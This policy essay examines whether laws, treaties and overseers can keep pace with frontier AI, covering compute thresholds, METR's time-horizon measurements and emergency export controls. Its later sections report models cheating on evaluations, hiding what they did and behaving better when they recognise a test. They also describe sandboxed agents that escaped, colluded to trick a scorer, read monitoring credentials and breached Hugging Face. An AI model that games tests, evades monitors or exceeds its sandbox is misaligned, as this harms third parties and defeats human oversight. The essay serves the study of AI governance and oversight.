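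The historian Niall Ferguson would settle for a deal between the two strongest powers, the United States and China. Ferguson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that China has reason to negotiate sooner than the Soviet Union did. Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up with the United States. China should want to talk now because it is behind, and therefore vulnerable. When the paper appeared in June 2026, China had no equivalent to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Ferguson compares the moment to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

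Ferguson fears that without a deal Xi Jinping might expect an American cyberattack and act first. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and China could try to control that supply without an invasion, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist. Ferguson thinks Washington would be in a weak position because it has used up many of its munitions in the war with Iran and now spends more on interest than on defence. He concludes that restraint is in America's interest too.

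Under Ferguson's proposal, the companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The American and Chinese governments would also use their joint dominance to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading. Anthropic estimated that others, including makers of open models, would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Counted from the date of Ferguson's paper, that would be between December 2026 and December 2027, which leaves little time to negotiate.

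Neither measure clearly limits what the leaders build. A company could keep its promise about releases while training a superintelligence for its own use, and a non-proliferation regime run by two powers would let both keep their best models. Ferguson calls this arms control, but he does not set a ceiling on either side's AI or explain how the other would check it. The agreement on releases would be fairly easy to monitor because anyone can see what a company sells to the public, but a limit on development would need the same inspections as any other treaty.

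Negotiators would also struggle to decide what counts as parity. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Any limits the governments agreed on could soon be out of date. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules.

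Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such a deal outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which also worries Ferguson. Ferguson's difficulty is that the American lead gives China a reason to bargain but the United States a reason not to. In May 2026 Anthropic was urging policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. An American president who thought that possible would have to fear war or loss of control more than he valued the lead to accept a deal.

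### A coalition without China

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies prepare together for hostile or uncontrolled AI. Government institutions would assess what the worst governments and criminals could do with the most advanced models, and what might happen if people lost control of one. Companies would help these institutions develop countermeasures, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens in secure laboratories. Because hostile states might build something quite unlike the companies' products, the coalition would also study methods that no private developer was using.

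This could restrain a leading developer inside the coalition. Zelikow and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance, but they note that courts often rely on expert findings when deciding liability for harm. If a government institute found catastrophic risks that far outweighed a model's benefits, the developer could face claims large enough to bankrupt it. Governments would also want enough access to frontier models to decide when to take "extraordinary measures" to secure them, particularly as AI began to improve itself. But the coalition aims to give democracies an advantage, so its members would be reluctant to stop their own best developer.

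The coalition could do all this without China's consent or inspections there, because it would test its own companies' models and monitor other countries through intelligence. For the same reason, it could not directly restrain a Chinese developer that took the lead, and its members could only try to prepare for that.

Schmidt put his name to this plan in December 2024 and to *Superintelligence Strategy* three months later. The two strategies would be hard to carry out together. China could mistake the coalition's pursuit of an advantage for a bid for dominance, which is grounds for sabotage under MAIM. The better the coalition protected its data centres, the more force China would need to disable them.

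## Whether rules can keep up with the pace of AI progress

Licensing depends most on whether rules can keep up, because a licensing authority has to judge models that did not exist when the legislature voted. Supporters of a ban mainly need a treaty to take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, though they would also need to lower its limits quickly as algorithms improve. Koonin, Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from laws on development, so slow lawmaking would weaken their case less, though hospitals and power companies also take years to improve their defences. Slow lawmaking would strengthen the argument that state power will set the limits, because a government can threaten a data centre without waiting for a statute.

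### How long laws and treaties take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, with more urgency after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, 63 months after its proposal. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

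Treaties have taken anywhere from about two years to 17.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Entered into force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | March 1970 | About 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | December 1986 | January 1989 | About 2 years |

The choice of starting date partly determines how long each treaty appears to have taken. The Montreal Protocol built on a framework convention that governments began negotiating in 1982, and counting from then, it took seven years. Still, two years is possible when the main governments want a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention also needed 65 countries to ratify it before it could take effect, whereas an agreement that started with the United States and China would need only those two.

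### How fast the models improve

The usual measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

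$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply success falls off. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With $k = 1$ it would be a quarter of $h$.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In METR's later figures, the horizon rose more than 270-fold in three years, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

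At the slower rate, the 63 months between the Commission's proposal and its enforcement powers contain

$$\frac{63}{7} = 9 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2^9 = 512.$$

The horizon would grow about 500-fold while one law went from draft to enforcement. At the faster rate, it would double about eight times in the last two years of that period, growing nearly 300-fold.

The factor of 500 describes the length of one kind of task and does not mean that AI became 500 times as intelligent or as dangerous. METR (2026) warned that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. Laws also don't have to change 500 times faster to keep up. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally well whether a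 model's horizon is a minute or a week, but a rule that names particular tests or quantities of compute can go out of date.

The recent measurements are also less certain than the trend line suggests. Although METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In March 2026 it added that errors in the estimated task lengths might make the best models' 50% horizons about 30% too high, though it could not rule out anything from no error to 60%. A 30% cut removes about half a doubling. At seven months per doubling, that would delay any given milestone by three or four months, which matters little for a law that takes five years.

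### How a compute threshold ages

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, because a given ability takes less compute to reach. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it falls tenfold in $\ln 10 / \ln r$ years. European negotiators settled on a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in December 2023, and the last column shows how much compute would match a run of that size after three years of such progress.

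| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years to match $10^{25}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | $4.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP |

The factor of three, which Scher and colleagues use in their treaty draft, comes from Ho and colleagues' study of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher later studied models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and estimated a factor between 16 and 60. He measured how little compute a latecomer needs to match an ability someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first, partly because the latecomer can train on the leader's outputs. The factor of six is a middle case between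 these estimates.

The highest rate probably can't have held for three years. If it had, a single chip like the one in the earlier examples could now match a 2023 frontier model after about 32 hours of training, and nobody appears to have done that. But even at the lowest rate, the compute needed to match the $10^{25}$ FLOP model would have fallen well below MIRI's proposed ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

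A fixed compute threshold works better for licensing than for a ban. Licensing is meant to cover the leading developers, who keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold continues to cover them. Over time it also covers companies further behind, which is expensive but not dangerous. A ban has to keep a dangerous ability away from everyone permanently, so its limit has to keep falling as the compute needed to reach that ability falls.

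### Is AI speeding up its own development?

These rates describe a period when people did nearly all the research, so past timetables may be a poor guide if AI takes over much of it. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, it thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according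 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered that share very uncertain. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but even if it were accurate, it would be compatible with the 1.9. Suppose AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work behind each improvement 12 times and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, as slow as before. Then

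$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12} = 1.9, \qquad f \approx 0.52.$$

AI would be accelerating about half the work. Even if it did that half instantly, progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast, so a larger speed-up would require AI to take over some of the other half. METR saw signs that this was coming. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, but METR expects work AI does entirely on its own to play a larger role soon.

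Whether the process would sustain itself depends on how quickly research becomes harder. Suppose one generation of models takes six months to develop. If research speeds up faster than it gets harder, so that each generation takes 20% less time than the last, all the generations together take at most $6/(1 - 0.8) = 30$ months, however many there are. In practice, a shortage of chips or electricity would eventually break the pattern, but regulators would have very little time before then. If difficulty instead grows faster than research speed, and each generation takes 10% longer than the last, the sixth takes almost ten months. A single measured speed-up can't show which path research is on. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this.

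Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That risk is real, but the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's judgement. METR has at least been willing to contradict the company. In May it found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

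In a recent dissent, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks select tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of runaway progress, would predict. Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released enough detail. METR's speed-up and Naam's slower growth in task length can both be right, since a tool that fails at long projects may still save its users a lot of time on short ones.

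Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. Naam says influential forecasts predict that AI will complete tasks next year that would take a person years, and he thinks they are badly wrong. OpenAI aims to have by March 2028 an AI system that can advance research. If a legislature began work in January 2027 on a law that took as long as the AI Act's rules for AI models, officials could start enforcing it in April 2032, about four years after OpenAI's target date.

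### Can officials update the rules faster?

Legislators can pass a law once and let officials update the numbers in it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the compute threshold, and Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a six-month delay would leave the threshold 1.7 times too high. If they fall 60-fold a year, it would be less than eight times too high. With the yearly adjustment in the American bill, the threshold could become 3 to 60 times too high. MIRI's draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change limits immediately for 30 days, during which a limit would become at most 1.4 times too high.

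Delegated powers therefore mostly solve the problem of keeping numerical limits up to date, at least at the lower rates of progress. But they don't help when the law regulates the wrong thing. An official who can change a limit on training compute can't use that power to stop a developer from improving a model by running thousands of copies of it as researchers. Officials must also be willing to use their powers, and each reduction in the limit would bring more companies under the law, giving them a reason to oppose it.

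A capability threshold, such as a legal duty to halt when a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, applies however little compute the developer used to train the model. But it depends on tests, which also become outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure. And a developer has to train the model, or much of it, before anyone can test it. The two kinds of threshold work better together, because officials can use compute to decide which training runs to watch and test results to decide when to intervene.

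### Emergency action and the Fable 5 case

Governments can also act without waiting for a new rule. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic were the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only on 9 June, the same day it gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The order prompted by Amazon's report reached the company at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

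On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. The department kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

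The order took effect quickly because the government used powers it already had. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

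Lawyers doubt that either power extends this far. The department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The military intelligence regulation also covers listed countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country. The department might reply that a rival could train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. No court decided the matter. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the customer's law firm.

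It is less clear whether the government had found a real emergency. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was, however, defending its own product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that no other department had to review it (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that review saves time but removes a chance to catch mistakes.

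The case is encouraging about how quickly a government could use emergency powers over superintelligence, but not about what those powers could achieve. Officials acted three days after the release, and Anthropic, which ran its models on servers it could switch off, obeyed within hours. The officials restricted access to two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training stronger ones. Three of its unreleased models finished training between July and October. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late to recall them.

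A legislature could write a better emergency power in advance, with authority over training and internal use, a short time limit, and prompt court review. Without such a statute, officials will use whatever existing law comes closest to fitting. The Biden administration drafted a rule in January 2025 that would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, so the department had to rely on more doubtful powers a year later.

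### How much time one country's rule buys

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months on benchmark scores. If one country holds back its developers, people elsewhere can get something similar without its permission in roughly that time. The suspension of Fable took up 18 days of those four months. The June executive order invites companies to give the government a 30-day early look, which would take up a quarter of that time. A law that took 63 months would take nearly 16 times as long as the four-month lag.

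The lag for a particular capability can differ widely from the average. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also identify the flaws in Amazon's report, so the lag there was zero. But Anthropic expected others to need six to 18 months to match Mythos's stronger hacking skills. The average is also based only on released models, so it leaves out whatever the leading companies are using internally.

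If the leader stopped, followers might slow down too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of extracting abilities from its models by asking them huge numbers of questions. If American companies withheld their best models, followers could no longer learn from them this way, and catching up might take longer than four months. Followers would still have their own researchers and chips, so a national rule could delay them but would not limit how capable their models could become.

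Four months is useful to people who have a plan for it, as the companies repairing their software did when Anthropic withheld Mythos. But it is far too short for the years of alignment research that supporters of a ban want, or for any treaty in the table above. A country that imposed a rule alone would need to have started negotiating with others beforehand.

Repeating METR's assessment every few months at several companies, with evidence that outsiders could examine, would show whether AI keeps accelerating its own development or the effect levels off. Governments could also run a drill in which they tell a regulator that a model halfway through training has shown a dangerous ability, then time how long a lawful order takes to reach the people who can stop the run. If that takes days and a new generation of models still takes months, officials with delegated powers could keep up even though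 legislatures can't. If a new generation takes only weeks, the limits will have to be in force before training starts.

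## Whether an overseer can tell if a system is safe

Licensing fails if nobody can judge whether a new model is safe, and a ban only postpones that judgement. The containment that Narayanan and Kapoor propose works only if the monitors notice trouble. The argument that state power will set the limits depends least on anyone being able to judge safety, though a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project would still have to guess what the rival's AI could do.

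### What a test can establish

When a model completes a task in an evaluation, the tester learns that the model can do at least that much. A failure is much less informative, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or different tools, or it might have deliberately underperformed. To measure a model's full ability more accurately, testers often switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, which also makes the test riskier.

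A test can also be too easy to measure the limit of a model's abilities. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't to estimate the model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

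Tests of behaviour have a similar limit. Suppose a model breaks the rules in a fraction $p$ of its tasks. The chance that it gets through $n$ tests without doing so is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean tests, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only those rates above the value at which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that breaks no rules in 1,000 tests could still break them in 0.3% of tasks. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it might break the rules 3,000 times a day, though most of those breaches might be trivial. To show that the average was below one a day, the tester would need about three million tests without a breach. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real work and the model behaves the same way in both.

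The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Rates this high are easy to detect. If a later model's rate fell to zero, testers would need to know whether training had removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it.

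### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real work might behave well only in the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, described an experimental training run in which the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that models misbehave less when they think they are being tested.

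This distorts the results more when a model recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it recognises a test, but breaks them in 10% of all other tasks. Testers would measure a rate of about 7.9% if it recognised 20.6% of tests, which is close enough to the truth to be useful, but 0.1% if it recognised 99% of them. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so counting its written remarks may underestimate how often it does.

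Researchers can count such remarks because current models write out much of their reasoning before they act. Developers also run software that scans this reasoning for signs of trouble. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to put more computing power into this monitoring, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. But OpenAI has said that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, became harder to monitor. If that continues, the monitoring OpenAI promised to expand will become less reliable.

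### Three scores for one model

Cheating can make a test of ability hard to interpret too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had better access than most outsiders get: the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

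METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this gave the model a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. A third treatment gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to Tabbit's *METR pre-deployment independent evaluation and cheating rate boundary* (2026). The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures reliable.

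If a legal duty applied to models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring and covered under the other two. The right score depends on the law's purpose. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, but an overseer worried about loss of control has reason to count at least some of it as success, because the ability to get around rules would help make a system dangerous. Legislators who write a capability threshold into law would need to choose the scoring method beforehand, or the developer and the regulator will each choose the score that suits them.

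### How a safety case tries to close the gap

Tests alone do not establish whether a system is safe, so many proposals also require a safety case. The developer states a claim, such as that staff can use a new model for research without risking a catastrophe. It then divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which parts of the argument are weak. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have had to produce safety cases for decades.

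A developer can argue that its model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Evaluations can support the first claim while models are weak, but the claim becomes harder to make as models improve. To support the second, the developer can hire people to attack the safeguards and report how often the attacks succeed. The evidence that a model wouldn't try is the weakest, because it comes mostly from behavioural tests, which the model may recognise as tests, and from the model's stated reasoning, which may leave things out.

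A case built on safeguards also depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25%. If whatever fools one always fools the other, they miss 5% together, 20 times as many. A developer can measure each monitor's failures in ordinary tests, but a capable model might look for a weakness they share.

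An overseer would get most of its evidence from the developer. A July report by a UN scientific panel found that safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. It also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Outside testers may also need a company's permission to publish, as METR did when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

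### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began in a test of this kind. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model kept for internal research. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They worked inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

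OpenAI had warnings weeks before the agents escaped. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery are thezvi's best guess from public information, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

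| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models under test reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an AI agent system it cannot identify |
| 18–20 July | OpenAI discovers that its own models were responsible |
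| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI first saw its models reach the internet about 46 days before the attack and 56 days before it told the public whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI said some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack itself but had to analyse it with a Chinese model because the safeguards on American commercial models interfered. Thezvi notes that Hugging Face had not applied to the programmes that give trusted defenders wider access.

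Constantin reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Safeguards can stop being independent in this way, because a system that escapes one may gain a way to interfere with another.

According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the results. The attack grew out of that effort.

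Some of the failures would have been simple to prevent. According to a journalist quoted by thezvi, the monitoring did not by default cover the separate system on which OpenAI evaluated models. The agents also ran without the software that automatically reviews and blocks risky actions. OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, an inspector could have found the fault in July by asking which systems the guardrails covered, without understanding the models' goals. But nobody ran those guardrails against these agents at the time. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and better monitoring would not remove the habits such training creates.

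The breach also shows a gap in proposals for testing before release. In September, Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and many governments endorsed it (Asianet Newsable, 2026). But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not meant for release, and the damage happened during a test. Constantin adds that Europe's incident reporting rules may not cover it. An overseer would have to inspect the conditions of a test before it began, as well as the results.

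### Who investigates afterwards

Even after the attack, outsiders struggled to establish what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

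The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they did not notice the model lying but were not confident they would have caught it. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think this model would sabotage the investigation, but he expects that future investigators will probably have strong reason to suspect the models they use.

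OpenAI's case was the most serious known, but Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Some of those breaches therefore stayed unannounced for about three months. In May, METR had published a survey of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. Several companies paused some training or testing after the incidents.

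### The UN panel's reading of the evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 experts. The panel devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the Hugging Face breach. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

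Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, listed three conditions that researchers had long warned could together produce loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three came together at OpenAI, "in a real system, not a laboratory" (the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). An overseer can work on any of the three, but the environment is the easiest to inspect. Inspectors can check a sandbox or an agent's network permissions as they would in any computer security audit.

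The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It argues that being able to stop these agents does not guarantee that more capable ones can be stopped, since those could understand a safeguard and plan around it. In the panel's press release, panel member Qinghua Lu called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. The brief makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. Shared reporting would help, because no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. But airlines learned from many accidents that each left the industry intact, and supporters of a ban doubt that superintelligence would allow that kind of learning.

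Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the phrase "loss of human control" confuses autonomy with a faulty reward on a task people gave the AI, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that blaming a "rogue" model lets the company avoid admitting it bungled an experiment. They are right that OpenAI ordered a hacking exercise and failed to contain it. But OpenAI did not order an attack on another company, and it took days to learn that one had happened. Those facts meet much of the panel's definition, regardless of what was happening inside the model.

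### The mathematical objection

Some computer scientists think no overseer could ever have a complete method for judging safety. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that the obstacle is mathematical. They build on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

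Suppose someone had a procedure, Harm, that always gave the right answer to whether a program would harm people. Take any program $T$ with input $I$, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The harm happens only if $T$ stops, so

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ stops on } I.$$

Anyone with the procedure could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program. They add that, for similar reasons, no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent, which is a problem for a law that bans superintelligence.

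A regulator can approve a system only when there is a proof or strong evidence that it is safe, and refuse all the others, including some that would have been safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the regulator doesn't need a procedure that is right about every program. Engineers already prove that certain programs, such as those for train scheduling, have the properties they want. People can sometimes settle hard individual cases too. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a tiny program that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and note that nobody knew whether another program of the same size would run longer before stopping. A volunteer project proved in 2024 that none does, although no general method exists for such questions.

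Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that proofs work for narrow programs with limited inputs, but that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as input. They concede that people use smartphones every day, confident for all practical purposes but without proof that no app will start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

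The theorem has little bearing on regulation, because it applies equally to programs that people use safely all the time. Regulation is difficult in practice because nobody can yet give strong evidence that the systems that matter most are safe. If the law required such evidence and no developer could supply it, the authority would have to refuse every application, and licensing would amount to a ban. If the authority accepted weaker evidence, it could approve models but would struggle to show that a developer's yearly risk was anywhere near the 0.2% in the earlier illustration.

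### Can a law require good goals?

Much of this evidence concerns what a system does, which is easier to regulate than its goals. Alfonseca and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in distinguishing capability control from motivation selection. Capability control limits what an AI can do, for example by isolating it, running it on weaker hardware or shutting it down automatically when it passes a set limit. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that serve people's interests.

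A law can require capability control in terms that an inspector can check. It can also require a process, such as publishing a description of how a model should behave and testing whether it does, or forbid an outcome, such as breaking into other people's computers. But an inspector could not check compliance with a rule that an AI must have human-aligned goals, because there is no accepted test of a system's goals.

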